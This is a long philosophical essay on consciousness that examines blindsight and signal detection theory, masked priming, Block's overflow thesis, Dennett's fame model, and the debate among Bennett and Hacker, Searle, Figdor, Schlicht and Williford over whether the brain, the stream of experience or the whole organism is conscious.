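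Jaworski answers that some activities simply are experiences, as water is H₂O. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was, and we likewise recognise seeing red by how it feels before scientists find out what the activity consists of. In one thought experiment, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Jaworski agrees that she learns new facts when she first sees one. He says she previously lacked an understanding of how the coordination works, which she couldn't have got from reading, just as nobody learns to throw a baseball from a manual.

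This explains why a complete description might be useless to somebody who has never had the experience. But it also makes it hard to check that the description is complete, since only people who already know how the activity feels can fully understand it. We can understand digestion without having felt it, and Chalmers will ask why seeing should be different.

Dupré, in *Hard and Easy Questions about Consciousness*, rejects the question. He argues that because we can sometimes say what an experience is like, we imagine an entity, the "something it is like", and then wonder how a brain could produce it. He calls this the fallacy of reification. He makes the same complaint about zombies, imaginary beings exactly like us except that they have no experience and are "dark inside". It isn't light inside our heads either, he says. In daylight it is light outside, and a zombie that found it dark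 there would keep bumping into things. Dupré is right to reject the picture of experience as an inner light, but a defender of the hard problem can reject it too and still ask whether a zombie feels pain when it stubs its toe.

The hard problem is just as hard for people who think that consciousness is a thing. If there were a field of consciousness, like the electromagnetic field, we could still ask why anybody feels anything when the field is present. A believer in the field would probably say that being felt is part of its nature, but someone who thinks that consciousness is an activity can say the same about certain activities, and neither has explained why anything is felt. The hard problem therefore gives us no reason to think that consciousness is a thing rather than an activity. Even the basic laws of experience that Chalmers proposes would work with activities, if they specified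 which activities are felt.

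## Can conscious processes be separated from unconscious ones?

A woman reading a newspaper is aware of the story and perhaps of the print, but not of her eyes jumping from word to word several times a second or of how she recognizes the marks as words. So even if consciousness is an activity, only some of what goes on in her as she reads is conscious, and it is natural to think that her mind has a conscious part and an unconscious part. Anyone who wants to explain consciousness by itself has to say where the conscious part ends and the unconscious part begins.

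### Blindsight

The best-known evidence that people can perceive things without being conscious of them comes from patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. A patient with damage on one side reports seeing nothing in all or part of the opposite half of his field of view. In the early 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked one such patient, known as DB, to guess about things he said he could not see. When they flashed a light in his blind area, he could point to roughly where it had been. He could also tell an X from an O. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

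Some vision is possible without the primary visual cortex because the eyes also send signals to the midbrain, by an older route that frogs rely on. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Nicholas Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, recalls a monkey called Helen whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. A year after the operation she seemed completely blind. Humphrey played with her and offered her treats, and seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid the obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor.

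Much of the evidence about people comes from a man known as GY, who lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. Experimenters usually give him a forced choice, such as saying which of two short periods something appeared in, and he has to answer even if he thinks he is guessing. A person with no information would be right half the time, but GY does much better. When he has to say which way something moved, he is sometimes right on almost every trial.

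Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, used the two-period test on 39 patients with damage to the primary visual cortex. Median scores were 85% for a drifting striped patch, 64% for pictures of faces and places and 54% for moving dots, where guessing would give 50%. They classed 20 of the 39 as having blindsight. But they did not systematically ask the patients whether they were aware of anything, so their results measure how common the remaining vision is, not how often it is unconscious.

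### Poor sight or no sight?

The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that patients with blindsight do see things in their blind areas, but so poorly and so strangely that they don't call it seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell a signal from noise (sensitivity) and how strong a signal must be before they report it (criterion). For example, two night watchmen may have equally good hearing even if one rings the alarm at every creak and the other only when he hears breaking glass.

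A patient's answer to "Did you see anything?" depends on his criterion. His choice between two periods does not, because he only has to pick the one in which more seemed to happen. On the theory's standard assumptions, the two results are

> proportion of "yes" answers when something was there = Φ(d′/2 − c)
>
> proportion of correct choices between two periods = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is sensitivity, c is how far the criterion lies from a neutral one, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was close to neutral when he chose between periods but about 1.87 when he answered yes or no. Someone with that criterion and a modest sensitivity of 1 would say "yes" to only about 9 stimuli in 100, and yet he would pick the right period about 76 times in 100. He would look like a case of blindsight even if he had a faint experience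 every time.

GY's own descriptions support this reading. He has compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background and to "a mouse under a blanket". Once, when the stimuli were very faint, he said his awareness score should be minus one or minus two. Phillips points out that there are no degrees of being unaware, so GY was probably grading very dim experiences. GY also has reasons to be strict, because he has thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood and has spent much of his adult life as a famous example of someone who perceives without awareness.

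Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* with an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues. The experimenters weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he could tell them apart no better than those on his blind side. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side, compared with 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, so he wasn't simply being cautious about the blind one. But his high bets predicted correct answers less well on the blind side.

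Phillips replies to such evidence that people can get equal scores from very different experiences. A colour-blind driver, for example, can identify a red traffic light by its position and score as well as anyone else. If GY's experiences on the blind side have no colour, shape or objects in them, he may well apply a stricter standard before he calls them seeing. Michel and Lau object that a vague sense that something is there can't explain how a patient tells one shape or direction from another. That explanation would require him to experience the feature he guesses correctly, and most of the reports don't mention such an experience.

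The two sides draw different conclusions from the same patient, a woman known as SL, whom Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*. Phillips infers from her results that she reported very weak awareness as no awareness when she could answer only yes or no. Michel and Lau observe that she did no better than chance on four of the five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time, which suggests that her awareness had little to do with the features she was trying to identify.

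Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, looked for a measure that does not depend on what patients say. They recorded pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements in eight patients. All eight reported some experience in the blind area, four of them only rarely. One man reported nothing at first, but his eyes responded strongly to the pictures. When the researchers interviewed him again and asked him to mention any sensation, even if it seemed unrelated to the pictures, he described a "feeling of movement" that regularly came with them. He had not known that the feeling had anything to do with vision.

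This case shows that "I see nothing" can be a poor guide to what a patient experiences, but not that a faint experience accompanies every good guess. Another patient in the same study had eye responses but rarely reported anything, and the researchers could not tell whether her responses were unconscious or she had experiences she did not mention.

Some patients with other kinds of brain damage have abilities that are harder to explain by faint experiences. Block describes people who can read a word only by working it out letter by letter. When experimenters flash a word too briefly for that, some of these patients can still guess something about its meaning. In one experiment they guessed better when they saw the word for a quarter of a second than when they saw it for two seconds. If they were relying on a dim glimpse, a longer look should help. Block suggests that the extra time tempts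 them to start spelling the word out, which interferes with the guess. But this could also happen if they were relying on a dim glimpse, so the case is only suggestive.

If Weiskrantz was right that blindsight is perception without any experience, then an unconscious process can sometimes do what we expected a conscious one to do. It doesn't follow that conscious seeing could go on without unconscious processes, and blindsight offers no example of that. Reports of pure awareness, in which people say they were aware of almost nothing, would be a more promising place to look for one.

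### Masked priming

Psychologists also look for unconscious perception in people with undamaged brains. In a typical masked priming experiment, a number appears on a screen for about four hundredths of a second, and a jumble of letters (the mask) immediately replaces it, so the viewer notices only the jumble. A second number then appears in plain view, and she presses one key if it is above five and another if it is below. She is usually faster, by perhaps two or three hundredths of a second, if the hidden number (the prime) was on the same side of five as the visible one. The experimenter then tells her about the hidden numbers and asks her which side of five each one is on. If she does little better than chance, the experimenter concludes that she processed them unconsciously.

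Sascha Meyen and colleagues have criticised the statistics behind this conclusion. Suppose the kind of prime changes a viewer's response time by 20 milliseconds on average, and her individual response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The difference will be clear over thousands of responses, but you could correctly identify the kind of prime from a single response time only about 54% of the time. So if the viewer guesses right on 54% of trials, her guesses contain as much information about the primes as her response times do. The priming effect looks stronger only because the experimenter has averaged the response times but not the guesses. Meyen and colleagues converted the results of well-known priming studies to a common scale, and most of them no longer gave good evidence that the response times were more sensitive than the guesses.

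Ben Newell and David Shanks have argued that psychologists test for awareness too crudely. Shanks has also criticised testing everyone's awareness and then analysing only the people who scored at chance, as if they were all unaware. Some of them will have been partly aware but scored at chance through bad luck, so the group's average would rise if they took the test again.

A cleverer design gives conscious and unconscious perception opposite effects. *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (Dennett, 2001) describes an experiment by James Debner and Larry Jacoby in which people were asked to complete the beginning of a word with anything except the word they had just been shown. When they were aware of the word, they could avoid it. When it appeared too briefly for them to be aware of it, they were more likely to use it. So the word affected them, but they couldn't use it to follow the instruction.

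Persaud and Cowey gave GY a similar task, asking him to say where a striped patch was not. At high contrast, he wrongly chose the patch's location 62% of the time. Phillips replies that we should expect this if GY picks the place that gives him the stronger impression unless he is sure he sees something there. The same could be true of a reader who faintly glimpses a word but doesn't trust the glimpse.

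*Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips, 2021) argues that we should assume perception is always conscious until somebody shows otherwise. The existing experiments don't force anyone to give up that assumption. But it concerns only perception, and even if it were true, a great deal would still happen unconsciously. For example, nobody experiences their brain combining the signals from their two eyes into one scene.

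### Can people experience more than they can use?

Block thinks experience often goes beyond what people can report, remember or act on. His best-known evidence is a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling flashed up to twelve letters in rows for a fraction of a second. People could name only about four letters, although they usually said they had seen them all. Sperling then played a tone just after the letters vanished, using its pitch to indicate which row to report, and people could name most or all of the letters in that row. Since they didn't know the row in advance, they must have briefly kept information about nearly all the letters.

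Block accepts the viewers' reports. He thinks they were phenomenally conscious of all the letters, each as the particular letter it was, but only about four could get into working memory, the small store in which people hold things in mind. He describes this by saying that phenomenology "overflows" access.

The psychologist Michael Cohen and Dennett offer a simpler reading. Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, suggest that the viewers stored the letters unconsciously until the tone directed their attention to one row. Before that, they were conscious of a few letters and of there being some others. This is also a form of access, because people can report that there were others. Cohen and Dennett support their reading with evidence that people overestimate how much they see:

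- When experimenters replaced some of the letters in a display like Sperling's with letter-like shapes, viewers still said that they had seen only letters.
- When a computer replaced every word on a page except those near the one that the reader was looking at with rows of x's, readers did not notice.
- When a photograph became more and more blurred and distorted towards its edges, people looking at its centre did not notice the difference from the original.

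The x's in particular make it hard to believe that a reader experiences the whole page in detail. But a person can see a shape and mistake it for a letter, or see two pictures and fail to compare them. The evidence shows that people are often wrong about how much detail they experience, though Sperling's viewers may still have experienced somewhat more than they could name.

### The perfect experiment

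Cohen and Dennett's main argument would apply even if we knew everything about such displays. They ask us to imagine surgeons who can isolate the areas of a patient's brain that process colour. Those areas work as before, but no signals leave them. When the patient looks at a red apple, he recognises it as an apple, because his other visual areas still work, but he says it has no colour. If that shade of red used to make him tense, it no longer does, because becoming tense would require a signal to leave the isolated areas.

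Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme have proposed that a visual experience consists of signals passing back and forth between visual areas. If those signals continue in the isolated areas, Block and Lamme seem committed to saying that the patient is experiencing red, although he sincerely denies it. Nobody could check this, because any evidence an experimenter might use, such as a word, a button press or a change of mood, depends on functions the surgeons have cut off. Cohen and Dennett conclude that theories which separate experience from every function are outside the scope of science. They do not mean that experience requires behaviour. They say a completely paralysed patient could still be conscious, because she could pay attention to what she hears and remember it.

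Block had answered this kind of objection by 2007. He proposed starting with cases in which people are confident about what they experience and nobody has reason to doubt them, and finding out what happens in their brains. We can then ask whether the processes that let people report an experience are part of it or only how we learn of it. If a theory that treats them as separate from the experience explains all the evidence better, we should accept it, even though it implies that some experiences go unreported and we can't check for those directly.

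This is how scientists usually learn about what they cannot observe, and they already do something like it with animals. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, a 2026 study, concluded that mice lose what seems to be conscious vision after damage to both the primary visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that connects to it. Mice cannot report what they see, so the researchers had to infer this from their behaviour.

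Block faces a difficulty because we know what light is without opening any fridge, but we can find the "switch" for experience only by relying on reports. One theory might identify experience with activity in the visual areas, and another with that activity together with access to it. Every report fits both theories, since people can report only experiences they had access to. Block therefore has to defend his theory as simpler or a better fit with what else we know about the brain, which is weaker support than a decisive experiment would give.

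But Cohen and Dennett take the patient's denial as a reason to think that he has no experience of red, and no further test could confirm that either. So the perfect experiment shows that tests could not settle whether he experiences red, but it doesn't show that experience depends on function.

Block's argument about the letters also doesn't commit him to any view about the patient. Sperling's viewers could have named any of the letters if the tone had been different, but the isolated activity could not become available to the patient while it stayed isolated. Someone can therefore believe that people experience more than they use and still doubt that they experience anything they could not use. I think the letter experiment supports at most the first of these claims.

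### The Cartesian Theater

Dennett thinks that the idea of isolated experience gets much of its appeal from a picture of the mind that goes back to Descartes, who believed that the nerves deliver their messages to the soul at a small gland in the middle of the brain. Few scientists still believe in such a soul, but many imagine that unconscious processes all over the brain prepare material and send it to some central place, where it becomes conscious. Dennett calls this place the Cartesian Theater. No such place is known, and it would not explain consciousness if it existed, because the theater's audience would have to be conscious of the show, and we would have to explain that consciousness in turn.

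Dennett proposes that consciousness is like fame rather than a theatre. A singer becomes famous by having a great deal of influence on other people, not by going to a special place or turning into a different kind of substance. Likewise, he thinks, the information that the kettle is whistling becomes conscious when it outcompetes other information and goes on to affect what you say, remember and do, without having to move anywhere in the brain.

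Dennett tells a story about a novelist, Jim, who is about to appear on a magazine cover and a famous television show when an earthquake destroys San Francisco. The world thinks about nothing else for a month. Jim has everything that normally makes a person famous, but he doesn't become famous, because the effects never come. Dennett holds that information can't be conscious for a few thousandths of a second without any effects, just as Jim can't be famous for a few minutes without any.

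Dennett accepts a version of the global workspace theory, but he warns that the wide availability of information in the brain is consciousness itself, not a cause of it. On his view, people who look for something further are like a tourist who believes that foreign money is worth only what it will buy, but that dollars also have a value of their own.

Dennett admits that the comparison with fame is awkward in one way: famous people are famous because other people are conscious of them, and the parts of a brain aren't conscious of anything. He therefore says that "clout" would be a better word. A more serious problem is that some experiences seem to matter even if they have little effect. Suppose a cramp wakes a man for a second, and he falls asleep again and remembers nothing. Dennett has to say that the cramp hurt only if it had enough effect on the man during that second, but most people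 would say that it hurt regardless of its effects.

Susan Blackmore (2024), in *A very special user illusion*, her obituary of Dennett, goes further and objects to the expression "conscious processing". She thinks that people who accept the global workspace theory often take it to mean that entering the workspace makes information conscious. In her view, no such change occurs. Some information has more effects than the rest, and we attribute consciousness to it afterwards, when someone asks what we are aware of. On this account, distinguishing conscious from unconscious processing preserves the idea of a Cartesian theatre.

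She is right about anybody who thinks that processes gain an extra ingredient when they become conscious, but people can use the expression without thinking so. We can call some singers famous and others obscure without believing that fame is an ingredient in the singers. Dennett himself wrote in 2001 that competition in the brain has important thresholds, and that the different consequences on either side of them best explain why we distinguish conscious events from unconscious ones. If he is right, there is a real difference between the two, though it need not be a sharp one.

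### Is "the unconscious" a thing?

People who reject the idea that consciousness is an inner entity sometimes replace it with an unconscious one. In 1898 the psychologist Boris Sidis reported that people who said they could not make out a distant or faint figure could still guess surprisingly well what it was. He explained their guesses by positing that each of us contains a "secondary subwaking self" that perceives what the waking self cannot.

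Di Francesco and Marraffa (2013), in *The unconscious, consciousness, and the Self illusion*, argue that although Freud wanted to get away from a psychology centred on consciousness, he described the unconscious by starting from the conscious mind and taking the consciousness away. The unconscious he described was still much like a person, with its own wishes and ideas.

The philosopher David Pears later made this explicit in a theory of self-deception. A drinker who persuades himself that he has no problem seems to be both the deceiver, who knows the truth, and the deceived, who does not. Pears divided him into a main system and a smaller system that is organised like a person and manages what the main one believes. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that a system that can weigh different ways of manipulating somebody almost has to be conscious itself. So Pears had explained the drinker's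 self-deception by putting a second conscious agent inside him. Donald Davidson also divided the mind, but more carefully. He meant only that a person can keep two contradictory beliefs apart, and he called the wall between them a metaphor.

Di Francesco and Marraffa prefer the unconscious of cognitive science, which consists of many processes that handle information and don't resemble persons. A process that detects the edges of objects, for example, has no wishes and cannot deceive anybody. This avoids Freud's difficulty, but the difficulty returns if we treat these processes as a single agent, as people do when they conclude from Libet's experiments on the timing of decisions that "the unconscious" decides before we do.

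One could also deny that any mental process is unconscious. Some nineteenth-century psychologists held that apparently unconscious mental events belong to a second stream of consciousness, split off from the first. Kastrup defends a similar view in *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious*. He argues that we confuse having an experience with being aware that we are having it, and that all mental processes may therefore be conscious even when we cannot notice them. The distinction is good, and Block's example of the man who has been hearing a drill without realising it depends on something similar. But the man's noticing the drill at noon gives us some reason to think that he heard it earlier. We have no such reason if an experience can never be noticed by anyone, and Kastrup's proposal is as hard to test as the claim that the patient in the perfect experiment sees red.

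The most popular modern division of the mind is between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the terms famous with problems like this one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of ten cents, and some then work out that the answer is five. The terms make it easy to describe the two systems as agents, with System 1 giving the wrong answer and System 2 correcting it.

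Critics such as David Melnikoff and John Bargh point out that the features supposed to define the two systems don't reliably go together. A skilled typist's movements are fast and take little effort, but she makes them on purpose. Someone who sees the word "red" printed in green ink can't help reading it, but he is conscious of what it says. The answer "ten cents" is a conscious thought, even if the person has no idea how he arrived at it. If being fast, effortless, unintended and unconscious are separate features, no single system has all of them, and "System 1" is at best a loose label for processes that have some.

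Kahneman told his readers that System 1 and System 2 were fictitious characters. The fiction does little harm as a way of saying that people often answer before they have thought. It is a mistake to use it as an explanation, because "System 1 answered" means only that the person answered quickly. It is also a mistake to use it as an excuse, as if someone else had answered.

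## What is conscious: the stream of experience, the brain or the whole organism?

When a woman works out that the ball costs five cents, the thought is hers, but it is hard to say what she is. She looks like a living human animal, but most of that animal has nothing to do with arithmetic, and a surgeon could replace its hip without affecting her ability to do sums. So perhaps the thinker is only her brain. Or perhaps a thought needs no owner beyond the stream of experiences it belongs to, and the animal and its brain only keep that stream going. Someone who accepts that consciousness is an activity still has to choose between these answers.

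### The part-whole fallacy

Many neuroscientists write as if the brain were the thinker. Crick wrote that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker think such sentences are senseless rather than false. They call the mistake the mereological fallacy (from the Greek *meros*, "part"), which means ascribing to a part something that makes sense only when ascribed to the whole. *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), a review of the debate that followed, reports that they compare it to saying that your racket is playing tennis.

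The complaint goes back to Aristotle, who thought that calling the soul angry was like saying that it weaves or builds. In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny made a similar complaint about talk of brains. He called the mistake the homunculus fallacy, after the little man that such talk seems to put inside the head. Bennett and Hacker blame Descartes. They think neuroscientists have merely replaced his immaterial soul with the brain.

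Bennett and Hacker's argument depends on how we use psychological words. A small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa may look for it there and seem puzzled if it's gone. We can say that she thinks the cat is under the sofa because she behaves in ways like this. No part of her brain can look under a sofa or seem puzzled, so nothing it does would count as thinking that the cat is there. Bennett and Hacker are not equating thoughts with behaviour. A patient can hide her pain, but she is the kind of creature that can show it.

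Words for sensations can apply to parts of an animal, since a leg can hurt and a back can itch. Bennett and Hacker therefore can't rely on a general rule that psychological words apply only to whole animals, and have to make their case word by word. Sensation words don't apply to the brain in the same way, because its own tissue has no nerve endings for pain.

Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, accept that the mereological fallacy is not strictly a fallacy, because it is a misapplied description rather than a bad argument. But it can lead to bad arguments. Someone who writes that the brain decides may then conclude that the person does not, which is the double-subject fallacy that Mudrik and Maoz found in neuroscientific texts.

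### Personal and subpersonal explanation

Dennett (2007), in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, replied that he had already made the point in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he distinguished two levels at which we can explain what somebody does. Suppose a cook snatches her hand away from a hot pan. At the personal level, we say that it hurt. If we ask how she could tell that it hurt, there is nothing more to say at that level, because she simply could. At what Dennett called the subpersonal level, we can describe how signals run from her fingers to her spinal cord and back to her arm. But he thought that we have then stopped talking about pain, and that it would be a mistake to look for the pain among the signals.

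The subpersonal level cannot replace the personal one. A man who signs his name may be paying a bill, making a will or giving an autograph, and the nerve signals that move his hand could be much the same each time. To know what he did, we need to know what he intended and what the paper was.

Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-personal*, defends the early version of Dennett's distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels and thinks that later writers lost sight of it. According to Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, one group of later writers used it to separate giving somebody's reasons from giving causes, and many philosophers of psychology use it to separate beliefs from other states that carry information. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness*, defends the claim that matters for the question of what is conscious, which is that consciousness, like thought and action,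 exists only at the personal level. Elton thinks that Dennett agreed, although many readers think Dennett explained consciousness by subpersonal processes.

Bennett and Hacker deny that Dennett anticipated their distinction between wholes and parts. He refused to ascribe pain to the brain because he thought that brain processes are mechanical and pains are not. Their distinction applies to machines too. A clock keeps time but none of its wheels does, even though keeping time is wholly mechanical. They are right that the two distinctions differ. The cook's weight, for example, belongs to her as a whole but has nothing to do with her sensations or reasons.

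Dennett also defended the way neuroscientists talk. He agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense. But a child with only a hazy idea of what doctors are can sort of believe that her father is a doctor, and Dennett thought that part of a brain could likewise sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Here he was applying what he called the intentional stance, predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, explains that Dennett applied the stance to the brain by ascribing simpler and simpler psychological properties to its parts. He hoped to reach parts so simple that a mechanism could do their jobs.

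Bennett and Hacker answer that we credit the child with even a half-belief because of what she says and does, such as pointing at her father's office when somebody asks where the doctor is. They say that a brain resembles an ocean at least as much as it resembles a believer, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They also doubt that describing the brain in these half-psychological terms explains anything. Saying that one region of the brain sort of remembers for a short while doesn't explain how people remember.

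They are right that the words explain nothing by themselves, but they underrate what scientists can do with them. Vision scientists say that the visual system assumes light comes from above. In a photograph of a crater lit from the top of the picture, the upper edge is dark and the lower edge is bright. If you turn the photograph upside down, the crater often looks like a hill. "Assumes" is short for a claim about how the visual system responds to shading, which anyone can test with a photograph. The word does no harm as long as the scientist can replace it with a description of the response. It is much less clear what "sort of conscious" would be short for, so Dennett's defence of words like "assume" does not show that a brain can be conscious.

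### Where conscious states occur

Searle wanted to use words in their ordinary senses. He thought the brain causes conscious states and that they occur in it, just as digestion occurs in the stomach. He also described human beings as embodied brains.

Bennett and Hacker first ask what experiment could show that the brain is conscious rather than the animal. Neuroscientists can find out which brain states go with being awake, but the patient, not her brain, falls asleep and wakes up. We could agree to call her brain conscious whenever she is, but they see no reason to, since it would explain nothing new. They also reject the idea that the brain thinks as the stomach digests. If you ask a man where he decided to marry, he will say in Rome, not in his prefrontal cortex. You can open a stomach and see food being broken down, but to see thinking you have to watch someone think, such as a surgeon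 at work or a chess player.

This last argument is poor. In *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, his review of the exchange, Sage objects that many processes are hard to see with the naked eye, and that people who thought the heart was the seat of love might once have found it absurd to say that it pumps blood. The argument about Rome is not much better. A man can digest a sandwich both in the library and in his gut, so he may also decide both in Rome and in his head.

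But Searle cannot show that people are brains just by showing that conscious states occur in the brain. A sandwich is digested in the gut, but the man ate lunch, not his gut. Bennett and Hacker distinguish where a conscious state occurs from what has it, and they accept that their reasons for denying that the brain thinks do not settle where thinking occurs. They also point out that if a 160-pound man were strictly speaking an embodied brain, he would weigh three pounds, be seven inches tall and have no brain, since brains do not have brains.

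Searle held that even a pain in the foot is located in the brain, because the brain forms an image of the body and the pain is part of that image. This let him say where an amputee's pain is when his missing foot seems to hurt, since it can hardly be in the empty space where the foot would have been. Bennett and Hacker reply that a pain is in a foot as a crease is in a shirt. If the shirt is in a suitcase, it doesn't follow that there is a crease in the suitcase. It seems to the amputee that his foot hurts, and we don't have to treat the pain as an object that must be somewhere. This is a good reply, and it applies the reification objection to a single experience, but Searle can still say that whatever makes the foot seem to hurt happens in the brain.

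Searle also objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so saying that brains think does not confuse a part with its whole. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* agrees that it is unclear whether brains are parts of persons. It defends a middle position, on which brains do not think but we can sensibly call the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, an organ for remembering. Bennett and Hacker answer Searle with a comparison from 2006, when Britain was still in the European Union. London was part of the United Kingdom, which was a member of the Union, but London was not a member. Similarly, Jack is a person and his brain is part of Jack, but his brain is not part of a person in the sense of sharing that status.

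### Neurons that decide

In *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of her book on psychological words in science, the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that the charge fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who know about it do not endorse it. Bennett and Hacker appeal to the rules for using words, but speakers make those rules by the way they talk. If competent speakers understand one another when they say that neurons decide, and keep saying it after hearing the objection, this is some evidence that no rule forbids it.

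Bennett and Hacker can reply that people may agree on a form of words and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. The zoologist J. Z. Young, for example, wrote that brains contain knowledge as books do. But a book contains knowledge because somebody wrote it in a language that others can read, and nobody writes in a brain. We may learn things from a brain, as we learn a tree's age from its rings, without anybody having recorded them there.

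Figdor thinks that biologists mean such words literally when they apply them to flies, plants and neurons, and that they may be right. *Pieces of Mind*, a review of her book, summarises an argument from simplicity. Scientists use the same models for humans and other living things, so the simplest hypothesis is that the models describe the same capacities. For example, a model in which evidence builds up to a threshold fits the choices of both people and fruit flies. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor adds that we may have learned about minds from our own case, but that this doesn't make our case the standard for all others. She thinks the most serious rival view is that scientists use the words in a technical sense. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she challenges its supporters to tell the two senses apart without assuming what they want to prove.

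The argument from shared models is weaker than it seems, because one equation can describe very different things. The same mathematics describes a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in a simple electrical circuit, though only the weight bounces. Even if a neuron literally decides, it may do so without feeling anything. Figdor's objection therefore supports neuroscientists' claim that brains decide more than it supports the claim that brains have experiences.

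### Schlicht's argument for the organism

Ordinary usage has not settled what has experiences. In *Explaining Subjective Character*, a commentary on the philosopher Kenneth Williford, Schlicht (2015) argues from the structure of experience rather than from ordinary usage. Williford holds that the subject of an experience is the experience itself, or the stream it belongs to.

Whatever we experience seems to appear to someone, but the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported that when he looked for this someone he found only more experiences, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. To reconcile these observations, Williford proposed that an episode of consciousness is aware of itself as well as of its objects. The episode can then be what the objects appear to, so there is no need to look for anything else.

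Schlicht asks how much counts as one episode. Suppose a woman sees a red tomato while a lorry rumbles past. If seeing the red is too simple to be an episode, Williford has explained why the whole experience is conscious but not why the seeing of red is. He still needs to explain how the red becomes part of the whole, and Schlicht thinks this explanation would account for consciousness without appealing to self-awareness. If seeing the red is an episode by itself, the red has one subject and the rumble has another, and Williford needs to explain how the two subjects make up one woman. Strawson accepts something like this consequence, since he thinks a self lasts only as long as a single experience. Schlicht sides with Kant, who observed that if each experience had its own self, he would have a self as varied as his experiences.

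Schlicht's own argument has four premises:

1. A conscious experience is like something for a subject.
2. When somebody sees, wants or believes something, a subject is directed at what she sees, wants or believes.
3. The subject that is directed at things is the same as the subject for which experience is like something.
4. Many ways of being directed at things, such as seeing, grasping and feeling an emotion, involve the body, and only a whole organism can have them.
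5. So the subject of experience is the organism.

To support the third premise, Schlicht says it would be odd if one subject saw the tomato and another was conscious of it. For the fourth, he points out that people move their eyes and heads to see, and that posture and facial expression may be part of having an emotion. Some patients with brain damage cannot tell by looking which way a slot is turned, but they turn a card correctly when posting it through. They therefore seem to have an understanding of the slot that they can express only with their hands.

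The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which someone who thinks the brain is what is conscious can reject. A crane driver needs the crane to lift a steel beam, but the driver is the one who lifts it, and he is distinct from the crane. Likewise, a brain might see a tomato by using eyes and a neck. Schlicht, Bennett and Hacker would reply that a body is not a machine that somebody inside it operates. But that is the point in dispute, and the evidence about eye movements and posture fits both accounts.

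### Williford's reply

Williford replies in *Individuation, Integration, and the Phenomenological Subject* that Schlicht conflates two meanings of "subject". The metaphysical subject is whatever has the experience, or whatever the experience occurs in. The phenomenological subject is whatever the objects of experience seem to appear to. When Williford's dog Skipper sees his food coming, Skipper is the metaphysical subject, and we are right to say that he sees it. Williford's theory doesn't require the absurd claim that an episode of consciousness sees the food. He denies only that the whole dog could be the phenomenological subject.

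Williford has two reasons. First, he thinks we are aware of the phenomenological subject in every experience. If that subject were the organism, we would be aware of ourselves as organisms all the time, and we are not. Schlicht can answer that people are often aware of a thing without being aware of what it is. A man may see a spy at the bus stop every morning without realizing that she is a spy, and he may likewise be aware of himself without noticing that he is an organism. Williford says he might accept a claim of this sort, depending on how Schlicht explained it.

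Secondly, Williford thinks that consciousness goes on in the brain and needs the rest of the body only to keep the brain working. Machines can already do the work of the heart or lungs. He says they could in principle do the rest of the body's work too, and that a brain in a vat would then be conscious although it was an organ and not an organism. He takes dreams, hallucinations and the experiences of almost completely paralysed patients as evidence for his view. He also warns against inferring that one thing is part of another because the second depends on it. Human consciousness depends on breathing, but it also depends on the stability of protons, which nobody counts as part of consciousness.

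The warning is fair, but dreams show only that experience can continue without much perception or movement, not that it can continue without an organism. A dreamer's brain receives few signals from her eyes and sends few to her legs, but it is still inside a living body. Cases in which brain tissue is isolated are a better test of whether experience requires an organism.

Schlicht's own theory gives Williford some support. Schlicht thinks that a perception becomes conscious when it joins a larger brain state that also represents the condition of the whole body. On this theory, the brain has to represent a body, and it can represent a foot that is no longer there. A brain in a vat might therefore meet this condition if it kept representing its former body. Schlicht could add that the brain must also be regulating a living body, but he would then have to explain why that matters to how things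 feel.

Williford does not think that representing the organism is enough. An organism that represented a body exactly like its own might be representing a duplicate in the next room, just as a traveller can have an excellent map and not know where she is on it. To know that the represented body is its own, the organism must already be able to refer to itself without relying on that representation. Williford thinks that this basic self-reference comes with being conscious at all, so organisms can recognise themselves as organisms only because their experiences already have it.

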